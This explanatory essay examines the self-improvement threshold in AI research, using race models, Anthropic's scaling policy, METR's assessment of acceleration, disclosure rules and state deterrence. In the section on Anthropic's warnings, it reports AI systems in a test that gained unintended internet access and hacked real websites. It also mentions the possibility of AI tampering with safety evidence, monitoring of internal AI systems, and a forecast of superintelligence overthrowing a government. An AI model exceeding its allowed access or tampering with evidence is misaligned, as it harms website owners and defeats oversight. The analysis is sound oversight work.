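None of these events is the self-improvement threshold. A company could cross it well before its AI surpassed any expert. It could also automate all its research without an explosion, if r were below 1.

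The November forecasts are less independent than they look. Cotra, Lifland and colleagues, and Patel published within eight days of one another, and all relied on the same METR assessment. Kokotajlo and Lifland also commented on Cotra's draft. Suppose a reader initially sees a 20 percent chance that the threshold is near, and an alarming forecast is twice as likely if the threshold is near as if it is not. Three independent alarming forecasts would raise the reader's estimate to 67 percent, but three that repeat one piece of evidence should raise it only to 33 percent. The forecasters may still have been right to revise their estimates in the same direction, since good evidence should affect all of their forecasts.

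### The case against a sharp threshold

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI to transform society and its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but they think the speed of human and organisational change will determine how fast the transformation happens. For example, AI may find new drugs much faster, but clinical trials will still take years unless people reform them. An earlier essay by Narayanan and Kapoor, *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute), likens AI to electricity and the internet. A 2025 podcast with Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, *AGI is Still 30 Years Away*, includes a similar point about the Industrial Revolution, which required changes in farming, transport, law and finance as well as more horsepower.

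Change may also be gradual inside the laboratories. Most tests of AI research use tasks with answers that are easy to check, and Kapoor and colleagues see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on those tasks and on open-ended work. When they had AI agents do open-ended research, expert reviewers rejected the resulting papers. Smith's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* (2026) summarises work by the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, who find that each unit of AI progress has cost more than the last. If this is right, AI will take over research piece by piece, at rising cost, and a company that gets ahead will still have to wait for its customers and regulators.

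Change could still be fast in a laboratory even if it is slow in hospitals, because an AI company can use a new model the day it is ready. Kapoor and colleagues take recursive self-improvement seriously enough to plan regular tests for it. Sceptics also have a poor record of predicting AI capabilities. Smith recounts that the writer Ramez Naam saw no sign of faster AI progress in late September, less than six weeks before METR published its assessment. Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, recalls that superforecasters in a 2022 contest gave AI a 2.3 percent chance of achieving a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and AI did so in July 2025. Williams is broadly sympathetic to the sceptics but thinks their best arguments are about the speed and scale of change, not its direction.

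If Kapoor and colleagues are right, companies that race for a lasting advantage would gain much less from winning than they expect, while the danger of rushing may be as large as ever. In the example from Tan's model, deployment costs 10, and there is a 20 percent chance of a disaster that costs each of two rivals 100. If the rivals think victory is worth 70, they expect a combined gain of 6 when one deploys. If it is really worth 10, they lose a combined 42 on average, and neither would have wanted to deploy first had it known. Proof that a lead would not last could therefore restrain racers in that model, even though learning that a disaster would be worse would not.

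### A race between believers and sceptics

Most race models give every racer the same beliefs, which is unrealistic given the forecasts above. To see what difference this makes, suppose the two firms in the patent race described earlier hold different beliefs and never revise them. One firm, the believer, thinks a unit of effort gives the chance of success assumed in that example, so it expects the discovery to be months away. The other, the sceptic, thinks a unit of effort gives a tenth of that chance, so it expects the discovery to be decades away.

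| What the firms believe | Believer's effort | Sceptic's effort |
|---|---|---|
| Both are believers | 0.68 | none in the race |
| They disagree, and each knows it | 0.41 | 0.10 |
| They disagree, but the believer assumes its rival agrees | 0.68 | 0.10 |
| Both are sceptics | none in the race | 0.09 |

A believer that knows its rival is a sceptic cuts its effort by about 40 percent, because a slow rival is unlikely to win. If it wrongly assumes that the rival shares its view, it races as hard as it would against another believer. American companies could be making this mistake about Chinese ones, if the professor's description is accurate and still holds.

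Disagreement is less reassuring when crossing the threshold brings a shared disaster, because the firm that sees the least danger then sets the pace. Beliefs also spread between firms. Patel's *Paul Christiano* (2026) reports that Christiano, who recently joined OpenAI's board, sees a one-in-three chance of superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government within a year if nobody slows down. Christiano was speaking as a private citizen, but rivals can hear such forecasts and see how much the forecasters' companies spend. A sceptical firm might take that spending as evidence, much as firms in Choi's model learn from a rival's success. If it became a believer too, both firms in the example would race at 0.68.

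## What companies and governments have done as the threshold seemed to near

A company that slows down or buys more chips risks money on its beliefs, while forecasters lose little by being wrong. Anthropic's conduct in 2026 is unusually easy to follow because the company published a threshold for automated research, let METR examine how close the company was to reaching it, and described the result in filings for its stock-market listing.

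### A threshold set at double speed

A company threshold is a level of capability or acceleration at which a developer has said it will add safeguards or take other steps. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a voluntary set of rules, includes one for automated AI research. Under the version that took effect on July 8, Anthropic considers the threshold met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if progress accelerates dramatically. Deciding whether the second condition is met takes three judgements.

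| Condition | Why it is hard to judge |
|---|---|
| Progress is twice as fast as it would be, or ever was for long, without much help from AI, or the company expects it to be | Someone has to choose the baseline |
| Automated research plausibly explains a substantial part of the doubling | Staff disagree about the causes |
| If the trend continues, it seems likely to bring even greater acceleration | The answer depends on returns to research effort, which nobody knows well |

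Doubling the pace is a demanding standard. In Anthropic's example, training compute and algorithmic efficiency each used to triple in a year, for a combined ninefold gain. At double the pace, two years of gains fit into one, so the yearly gain is 81-fold (9 × 9).

The baseline matters just as much. Anthropic compares the present pace with the fastest it sustained over at least three generations of models, while METR's main estimate compares it with the average from March 2024 to October 2025. If the fastest stretch was 20 percent faster than that average, a factor of 2 on METR's measure would be about 1.7 on Anthropic's.

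Only the condition about further acceleration resembles the self-improvement threshold. As the example of the two laboratories with the same speed showed, progress that has doubled in pace can slow again or keep accelerating. A company could therefore meet its own threshold without being near the self-improvement threshold, or pass the self-improvement threshold while its measured speed was still well below double.

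### What crossing it triggers

Anthropic has promised that, for models this capable, it will log all critical AI development and use AI to search the logs for security threats and worrying behaviour by staff or AI systems. It has also promised to pursue ambitious security research, test Claude's alignment systematically, and publish reports on the results for outside experts to review. None of these steps requires it to slow its AI development.

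Anthropic recommends much stricter standards for the industry, but says it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally." Under these standards, a developer at the self-improvement threshold should be able to argue convincingly that even its most privileged employees, including the chief executive, could not use its models to cause a catastrophe. It should also show that its models are unlikely to cause one on their own, allowing for the possibility that AI systems have tampered with the evidence.

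Earlier versions of Anthropic's policy had promised enough safeguards to keep the risk from its own models acceptable, whatever its competitors did. Anthropic dropped that promise in the third version, introduced in February 2026. It reasoned that if one developer paused while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. It kept some commitments that apply only when it can be confident that its competitors are doing the same.

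Hassabis and Amodei took that position in Davos in January, and it fits the models in which the firm that sees the least danger decides how far everyone goes. But restraint by one company still lowers the chance of catastrophe in Gan's scenario, and in Fudenberg and Koh's model of pacing it can even benefit the leading company if the hazard is high enough. Anthropic's argument is strongest when the danger is moderate and a lost lead is hard to recover.

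### From "less than 2" to "met"

Anthropic changed its public position several times within three months. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares the successive stock-market filings, and Mowshowitz gives the September figure.

| Date in 2026 | What Anthropic told the public |
|---|---|
| August | The speed-up is less than a factor of 2 |
| Late September | The speed-up is at least 1.5 |
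| October 26 | It might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards |
| November 2 | It "may imminently meet" the threshold, and has missed an acceleration before |
| November 9 | Its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, has not met the threshold, though this is uncertain |
| November 10 | It has met the threshold, judging by its overall rate of progress and the future models it expects |

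The August statement came from a risk report on Anthropic's models as of July 15. SiliconANGLE noted at the time that Anthropic was less confident than before that it was below the threshold. Anthropic expressed even more doubt in the private version, which METR read. According to Brinsa, Anthropic's central estimate there was a factor of just under 2. The company thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall."

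METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". In its review of the report, METR agreed that the July models posed little catastrophic risk but found it plausible that they had crossed the threshold. Zinner points out that most of the researchers involved, at METR and at Anthropic, still leaned towards thinking the models had not crossed it. Cotra, who had seen only the public version of METR's wider assessment, concluded in November that Anthropic was already past the threshold.

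METR would not have been surprised by an acceleration of 1.3 or 3, so a difference of 0.03 means very little. The people with the best access were arguing over whether the estimate was above or below a cutoff, when its error was many times larger than its distance from that cutoff.

Different tests also gave different impressions of the same model. The August report covered Model 2, an internal system that Anthropic did not plan to release. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, notes that it was only 1.5 points ahead on Anthropic's general capabilities index, or about a month of progress. But on a test of whether a model could stand in for Anthropic's researchers, it scored 62.8 percent, a large gain over Claude Mythos 5's 50.3 percent. Mowshowitz suspects that Anthropic built the model for internal work and didn't give it a full set of general skills.

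### How late the warning came

If the July models had crossed the threshold, Anthropic took almost four months to say so. At twice the old pace, that is nearly eight months of progress. In Gan's scenario, where most of the danger comes at the very end, a delay that long could leave almost no time to respond.

The reporting schedule allows longer delays. Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months, each covering its models as of a date up to 30 days earlier. A model that crossed the threshold just after one report's cut-off date might not appear in a report for seven months. Anthropic has also promised an analysis within 30 days of finding that a model in internal use is significantly riskier than those it has already covered, but this shortens the delay only if staff recognise the extra risk.

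Anthropic has missed problems in its own systems before. Mowshowitz points to a test in which AI systems had unintended access to the open internet 141,006 times and hacked real websites in three incidents. Anthropic found this only when trouble at OpenAI prompted a review of old records. An acceleration in research is harder to spot than a hacked website because there is no single event to find.

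The November decision is more encouraging in one respect, because Anthropic acted on what it expected from future models without waiting for conclusive evidence from its current ones. Its policy allows this, and a company that relied only on benchmark trends would always be late, because a trend shows up after the research that produced it. But outsiders can't easily check a company's expectations. According to Zinner, the filing does not specify which future models Anthropic has in mind, how much acceleration it expects or when, and METR could not publish the forecasts it had seen.

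At first the decision changed little in practice. Anthropic was still "evaluating the implications", and Zinner found no separate announcement in its newsroom or on its policy page. It is unclear whether the decision triggers the policy's strictest check, an outside review. Anthropic's rules require that review when a heavily redacted report covers a model that has crossed the threshold, but the decision concerned expected progress and named no model that had crossed it.

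In August, Mowshowitz had predicted that if a company's model crossed a threshold in a way that seemed harmless, the company would change the threshold or find some other way to ignore it. Anthropic did revise its policy four times between February and July. In April it rewrote the definition of the research threshold, which it described as a clarification that left the substance much the same. But it still declared the threshold met, just as it was trying to sell shares. This is only weak evidence against Mowshowitz's prediction, since a company can easily admit crossing a threshold that doesn't require it to slow down.

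### Calls to slow down

In June 2026, Anthropic wrote that slowing AI development, if it could be done effectively, "would likely be a good thing". An article from the Council on Foreign Relations quoted the passage and praised the warning, but argued that the company had understated both the risks and the difficulty of controlling AI systems. Tom's Hardware reported that Anthropic would slow down or pause only if rivals at or near the frontier verifiably did the same, and said this was obviously not going to happen.

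By August, prominent AI researchers had signed an open letter warning about recursive self-improvement. In September, Amodei called on the industry to slow down. The first concern he gave was that AI was increasingly building the next generation of AI.

Anthropic's October filing, written for investors, put more weight on speed. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads it as a plan to "close the loop" of recursive self-improvement, with a warning that the company will lose to its rivals if it fails. On this reading, Anthropic would let outside evaluators work inside the company but would adopt the rest of its pacing proposals only if the whole industry did. The warning about rivals may be partly routine, since a prospectus must list ways the business might fail.

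The combination drew criticism from people who share Anthropic's worries. Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026) reports that the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of advanced technology, and its chair, Max Tegmark, condemned Anthropic for racing towards AI that can build itself.

A call for everyone to slow down can also be self-serving, because it may protect whoever is ahead. How much it protects them depends on the rule. If every company had to stop on the same day, the current ranking would be frozen. If companies only had to stop at a certain level of capability, followers could keep advancing until they caught up, which is how pacing works in Fudenberg and Koh's model. Heavy paperwork would favour large companies under either rule. Anthropic recommends that outside bodies decide which developers must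 prove their systems safe, and that these bodies spare smaller developers unnecessary work. This partly addresses the concern about paperwork, but not the one about freezing the ranking.

### The November delay

On November 30, Amodei published a sequel to his September essay. Slashdot's *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model* (2026) quotes a TechCrunch report that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, partly to improve its security. Eadicicco's *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (2026) reports that the company also paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up.

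These steps restrain different parts of the race. Delaying pretraining postpones the next model and any help it would have given with research. Pausing releases keeps models from customers but lets Anthropic's own researchers use them. The company had already done this in August, when it kept Model 2 for internal use and did not slow development broadly, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Internal use drives recursive self-improvement, so a pause in releases may not slow it and may make it harder for outsiders to see.

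Six weeks is also short. With the numbers in Gan's scenario, if all three companies added six weeks of safety research before the dangerous period began, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 percent to roughly 71 percent. If only one did, the benefit would be smaller.

Anthropic delayed its training run alone, even though it had insisted in June that a pause by one company would do little except change who leads. It may have come to see the danger as greater, or thought its lead was large enough to survive a six-week delay, or its security may not have been ready. Any of these could explain the delay, so the delay is weak evidence of how close Anthropic thinks the self-improvement threshold is.

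The stock market's reaction is just as hard to interpret. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company's shares jumped on the news. If investors had believed a delay of a few weeks could deprive Anthropic of a decisive victory, the price should have fallen. The rise suggests they saw little commercial cost in the delay or were pleased by the caution. But investors were reacting to everything Amodei had announced, and one day's trading is weak evidence.

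### What Amodei wants from government

Amodei also wants the US government to be able to halt advanced AI development temporarily, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic delays its next AI model* (2026), which cites Bloomberg. This power could solve the problem Anthropic gives as its reason for not pausing alone, at least among American companies. A halt would not bind developers abroad, and Anthropic's policy calls for countries to harmonise their standards so that they don't compete by lowering them.

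A government with the power to order a halt would also have to decide when to use it. Anthropic, with full access to its own data and METR's help, changed its assessment from "less than 2" to "met" though no single measurement settled the question. Officials who waited for proof of a crossing would probably act too late, but to act earlier, on forecasts, they would have to defend a costly order with evidence that the companies regard as secret. Mowshowitz supports the writer Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic for that evidence.

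### What spending reveals

AI companies have promised to spend enormous sums on chips and data centres, which may look like proof that they are racing too hard while the threshold is still distant. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic had committed to buying $895.4 billion of computing power. Its third-quarter revenue was $17 billion, or $68 billion a year at that rate.

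Whether this is reckless depends on how fast revenue grows. The table shows how long Anthropic's total revenue would take to equal the commitments, assuming steady growth from the third-quarter level.

| Growth in revenue | Time until total revenue equals the commitments |
|---|---|
| None | 13 years |
| 1.5 times a year | 4.5 years |
| 3 times a year | 2.5 years |
| 10 times a year | 1.5 years |

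The calculation leaves out every other cost, so the real requirement is higher. But fast growth is plausible. Todd reports in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Anthropic's revenue had been growing about tenfold a year and OpenAI's three- to fourfold. For frontier companies combined, excluding Google's Gemini, revenue grew 3.2 times in 2024 and 4.7 times in 2025, and was growing at an annual rate of 8 times in the first months of 2026. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic's growth slowed in the third quarter, though he expects it to pick up again. A company that believed in the bottom row could sign these contracts without considering its rivals or self-improving AI.

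Mowshowitz calculates that Anthropic had also kept most of its investors' money, still holding $131 billion of the $141 billion it had raised. In the third quarter, however, it spent $5 billion on short-term computing power and went from an operating profit of $974 million to a loss of $567 million. Buying computing power at short notice suggests urgency, but the total does not show whether customers were waiting for service or researchers were waiting to run experiments.

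In the two-firm patent race model, a firm with no rival would work as hard as each of the two racers if the prize were 5.3 times as large. An outsider who saw only the spending therefore could not tell whether two firms were racing for a prize or one firm was pursuing a much larger prize alone.

The motives of meeting demand and staying ahead of rivals also overlap. Customers tend to choose the best model, so a company's forecast of demand is partly a forecast of whether it will be ahead. Revenue then pays for more chips, which help the company stay ahead. A better test would be how spending changes when only one motive changes. If rivals credibly slowed down and Anthropic cut its chip orders while its customers kept buying, that would suggest rivalry had been driving the orders. How a company divides its chips between research and serving customers would also be evidence, since a company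 that cared only about current demand would put far fewer into research.

Early spending does not show that a company thinks the threshold is close. Data centres take years to build, so a company that expected to need them in 2029 would have to order them well in advance. If the threshold turned out to be far away, the company could still use the chips to serve customers, whereas firms cannot recover the effort they waste in a patent race.

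The commitments may do more harm later by making it more expensive to stop. A company that owes hundreds of billions of dollars for computing power needs rising revenue to pay for it, and a long pause would threaten that revenue just when caution had become urgent.

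## Publishing the measurements: who learns what and how rivals respond

A company can measure its own acceleration and keep the result to itself, so the effect of measurement on the race depends on who else sees the result. Anthropic let METR publish its November assessment but kept the right to redact anything not already public. METR could state its main conclusions freely, and could disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether any finding depended on it. But Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to take out "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers."

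### How fast and how

That explanation implies a distinction between a laboratory's speed and its methods. Readers learned that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as before, but not which methods it used. Some of the redacted evidence falls between speed and methods because it concerns why progress sped up. Cotra notes that the public version omits METR's reasons for crediting AI with most of the current acceleration, and Mowshowitz notes that it also omits the analysis of bottlenecks.

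| Kind of information | What it reveals about the threshold | What a competitor could do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Speed, such as an acceleration factor | Whether progress has sped up | Judge whether it is falling behind |
| Causes, such as bottlenecks and the split of research spending | Whether progress is likely to keep speeding up | Move its money to where it pays best |
| Methods, such as training techniques | Little, without the other two | Copy them |

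The evidence about causes is the most useful for locating the threshold, because a doubled pace could fade or keep growing depending on what produced it. It is also hard to publish safely. To estimate r better, Chan and colleagues want to know how companies divide research spending among people, computing power for experiments, and computing power for AI that does research, but a rival could copy a division that worked.

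Even a speed figure alone can help a competitor by showing that such speed is possible, much as a rival's success encourages firms in Choi's model. Close competitors probably learned little from METR's figure, since they have their own coding agents and can measure their own progress. Governments learned more from it, as did developers who had doubted that AI could speed up research this much.

According to Brinsa, Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder in charge of its scaling policy, conceded that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other laboratories how to go faster. METR recorded the company's reasoning without endorsing it, and said readers had to rely on METR's judgement "much more than would be ideal."

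Keeping methods secret also preserves the lead that makes racing worthwhile. In Gan's model, companies that immediately published all their capability research would slow down, because none could get ahead. The redactions may keep other developers from speeding up, but they may also preserve Anthropic's incentive to race.

### After METR published

Forecasters reacted within days. Lifland and colleagues calculated that the acceleration METR attributed to AI was five months ahead of their *AI 2027* scenario. Mowshowitz changed his expectations only slightly, because people at the companies had already been saying openly that progress was speeding up.

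Anthropic's position changed too. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, Associated Press, 2026) quotes METR's finding that the company's public risk report in August "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring." Five days after METR published, Anthropic declared that its threshold for automated research had been met. But it had already warned investors that this might be imminent, so METR may have affected only the timing of the declaration, or had no effect at all.

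Investors could not show their reaction through a public share price, because Anthropic was still preparing to list its shares.

It is much harder to connect METR's findings to a decision by a rival or a government. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, supported giving independent evaluators employee-like access, but he did so in September, before the assessment came out. OpenAI published its pretraining loss later in November, and Anthropic published its own on December 4. The companies may have been matching each other's disclosures, but the order of events does not prove it. A company that bought more chips because a competitor was moving faster would not need to disclose its reason.

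Kelsey Piper has proposed that Congress subpoena Anthropic. A subpoena would give legislators the evidence that the public cannot see. Whether rivals also learned from that evidence would depend on how well Congress kept it secret.

### What governments ask to see

Chan and colleagues, including Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic, argue that governments urgently need better information about automated research. A government that watches only product launches could miss the start of an intelligence explosion. Because progress during one would outpace normal policymaking, governments would have to prepare their response beforehand.

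They suggest that governments consider requiring companies to report standard indicators to officials and outside auditors. Some indicators would help estimate how likely an explosion is, such as whether computing power or long training runs are holding research back. Others would help detect its start, such as the share of research contributions that AI produces and the pace of algorithmic progress. Companies would also report how they oversee AI used in important research decisions, and any incidents involving internal systems.

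Anthropic and OpenAI published internal indicators in September 2026, but Chan and colleagues find voluntary reporting incomplete and uneven. Without common definitions, even honestly reported figures can mislead, because companies and auditors may choose different baselines, as Anthropic and METR did.

Existing rules cover only part of this.

| Rule | What it requires | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
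| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Published safety frameworks, incident reports within 15 days, and summaries for the state of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use | Standard indicators of how fast AI is speeding up research |
| New York's RAISE Act, in force from January 2027 | Published safety frameworks, and reports of critical safety incidents within 72 hours | The same indicators |
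| The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which companies may sign to help show compliance with the AI Act | Safety reports tied mainly to putting a model on the European market | Full coverage of models that companies use only internally |

Chan and colleagues say mandatory frameworks either do not adequately cover the internal use of AI for research or do not specify which indicators to report. Incident reports do not supply the missing information, because a laboratory could double its speed without an accident. A model like Anthropic's Model 2 could help build its successor without ever being released to customers.

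### What auditors can add

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company cannot publish everything relevant to safety because some of it, such as computing and training information, could help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. Instead, Anthropic wants evaluators to understand its systems almost as well as it does and to publish their reasoned conclusions. It has also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators.

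Auditors can check an argument as well as its figures. METR said it would probably have rejected the reassuring conclusion of Anthropic's February risk report based only on the evidence in the report. METR's own tests of the model helped persuade it, as did the absence of public reports that the model had automated any key field. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, the report relied substantially on evidence that ordinary readers cannot see, including Anthropic's internal monitoring for signs of acceleration. METR asked Anthropic more than two dozen questions about it.

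This arrangement still depends on the company's goodwill. METR uses access and computing credits that AI companies provide, and Anthropic could decline individual requests during the November assessment. METR also did not try the unreleased models itself.

Chan and colleagues suggest that governments could require independent evaluations before a company uses a system internally, or place auditors permanently inside some companies. One of their models is the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which stations inspectors at power plants. They would apply the strongest requirements to companies near the frontier or above some level of research capability.

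### Imitation and targets

A published measurement can make a race worse even if it is accurate. A competitor that learns it is behind may hire more researchers, copy the leader or cut its safety work. This can happen even if the leader hoped to persuade everyone to slow down, because the same figure is evidence of both the technology's danger and its value.

Companies may also aim for a particular score. A company selling shares may want to look fast, and one that faces stricter rules above a certain score may want to stay just below it. If regulators acted at an acceleration factor of 2, for example, companies would have a reason to choose a baseline that gave 1.9. They could also tune models to the benchmarks behind an index, or avoid doing so, without much change in how useful the models were for research. Using several indicators would make this harder, especially if auditors could inspect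 the underlying data.

### Watching rivals in order to deter them

A state that sees a rival approaching the threshold may try to stop it. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) lists preventive war among the dangers of an AI race. If states believe advanced AI would let its owner dominate everyone else, they have an incentive to attack before a rival gets it. The incentive is especially strong if the rival cannot credibly promise not to use its AI that way.

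Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang build a deterrence strategy on this threat in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They expect rivals to sabotage a state that makes an aggressive bid for AI dominance. Rivals might begin with espionage and covert cyberattacks on training runs, and could eventually attack data centres physically. The authors call this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with nuclear deterrence, and hope it would discourage states from attempting an intelligence explosion.

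The strategy requires rivals to notice a dangerous project in time. Suppose a state would lose 100 if its rival crossed the threshold first. It can reliably prevent this through sabotage, but would then lose 20, including the risk of retaliation. It will sabotage its rival if it thinks the chance of an imminent crossing is above 20 percent. The table shows what happens if it receives a measurement that is right 80 percent of the time. All the numbers are invented.

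| State's initial estimate of the chance | Attacks without the measurement | Attacks with the measurement | Share of those attacks that are false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | Never | 26 percent of the time | 69 percent |
| 30 percent | Always | 38 percent of the time | 37 percent |

The measurement makes a relaxed state more likely to attack and a frightened state less likely to. In the upper row, most attacks would hit projects that were not near the threshold.

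An 80 percent success rate may also be optimistic. Even with Anthropic's cooperation, METR could only roughly estimate the company's acceleration, and a foreign intelligence agency would usually see less. In Burtsev's model, a laboratory can cross the threshold by clearing a backlog in code review, which would not show up in satellite images. Deterrence would be more practical if it were tied to something easier to observe, such as the amount of computing power devoted to automated research.

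Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang propose ways to make the standoff more stable. States could explain in advance which actions would provoke which response, and keep data centres away from cities. AI inspectors might one day confirm that a project was within agreed limits without revealing its secrets. Chan and colleagues also want states to clarify whether and how they would deter a rival from scaling up automated research. They favour norms for states to report early-warning indicators to one another, which would work best if the states had agreed beforehand how to respond.

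A state may also want to see what its rival is doing so that it can hold back safely. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe the usual argument for racing with a simple game, in which each state gets 3 points if neither races and 2 if both do. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0, so racing is the better choice whatever the rival does. They reject this game because it understates the dangers of racing. Suppose that any racing, by either side, creates a danger that takes 1.5 points from each state. A state that races alone then gets 2.5, which is less than the 3 it would get if both held back. But if its rival races, it still does better by racing too, getting 0.5 instead of −1.5. It should therefore hold back only if it is at least 80 percent sure that the rival is also holding back. Good evidence of the rival's restraint could then prevent a race that neither state wants.

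### The case for keeping the outcome uncertain

Eric Drexler argues in *Don’t Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race* that lasting uncertainty favours cooperation. States do not know what the next AI systems will do, whether those systems will work in a real war, or what their rivals already have. Drexler's example of the last problem is Volt Typhoon, a Chinese hacking operation that went undetected in critical American infrastructure for years. Automated research adds to the uncertainty by making sudden leaps more likely. No state can therefore justify high confidence in winning, which gives all of them a reason to look for safer arrangements.

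Drexler thinks removing this uncertainty could be dangerous. If it became clear which side would win, the losing side might see defeat as a threat to its existence and take extreme measures. It might, for example, explode a nuclear weapon high in the atmosphere to destroy data centres with an electromagnetic pulse, gambling that its opponent would not respond with deadlier attacks. A reliable public measurement of who was ahead could help bring about such a crisis.

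However, uncertainty has not always made competitors cautious. American doubts about Soviet missiles helped drive a build-up, and the students in Barrett and Dannenberg's experiment stopped cooperating when they did not know exactly where the danger began. These cases suggest that the effect depends on what competitors are uncertain about. Racing is less attractive when they don't know who would win, but they can become less willing to make sacrifices for safety if it is unclear where a shared danger begins.

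Drexler's essay also recommends "structured transparency", in which rivals verify agreed facts about each other's weapons and limits without learning the sensitive details. A state could then be sure that its rival was keeping an agreement while remaining unsure who would win if the two stopped cooperating.

### Who should receive which measurement

The same data would have different effects in different hands.

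| Recipient | What the data would make possible | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The public | Outside criticism and time to prepare | Competitors copy the leader, and companies tune their scores |
| Independent auditors | Checks on evidence too sensitive to publish | Everyone else has to trust them, and they cannot order a slowdown |
| The company's government | Rules that bind every domestic developer | Leaks, favouritism or a faster military programme |
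| Rival companies or states | Restraint that each side can make depend on the other's | A faster race, or sabotage |

Giving data to a government can be risky. Chan and colleagues warn that a government with the power to slow research could slow every company except a favoured one. A state could also use automated research to turn a modest military lead into a decisive one. If only officials knew that the threshold was close, rivals might suspect them of planning this. Sharing an early warning abroad could reduce the suspicion, but it would also let rivals know when to speed up their own research.

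An auditor could tell rivals only whether a company was within an agreed limit, which would reveal little about the company's methods. But that answer would be unreliable if it rested on an acceleration factor, because two competent auditors could easily give opposite answers.

Such answers would work better for facts that an inspector can establish directly. For example, Anthropic says it has postponed its next pretraining run until January. An inspector with access to its data centres could tell competitors whether the run had begun without revealing how fast the company's research was going or what it had discovered.
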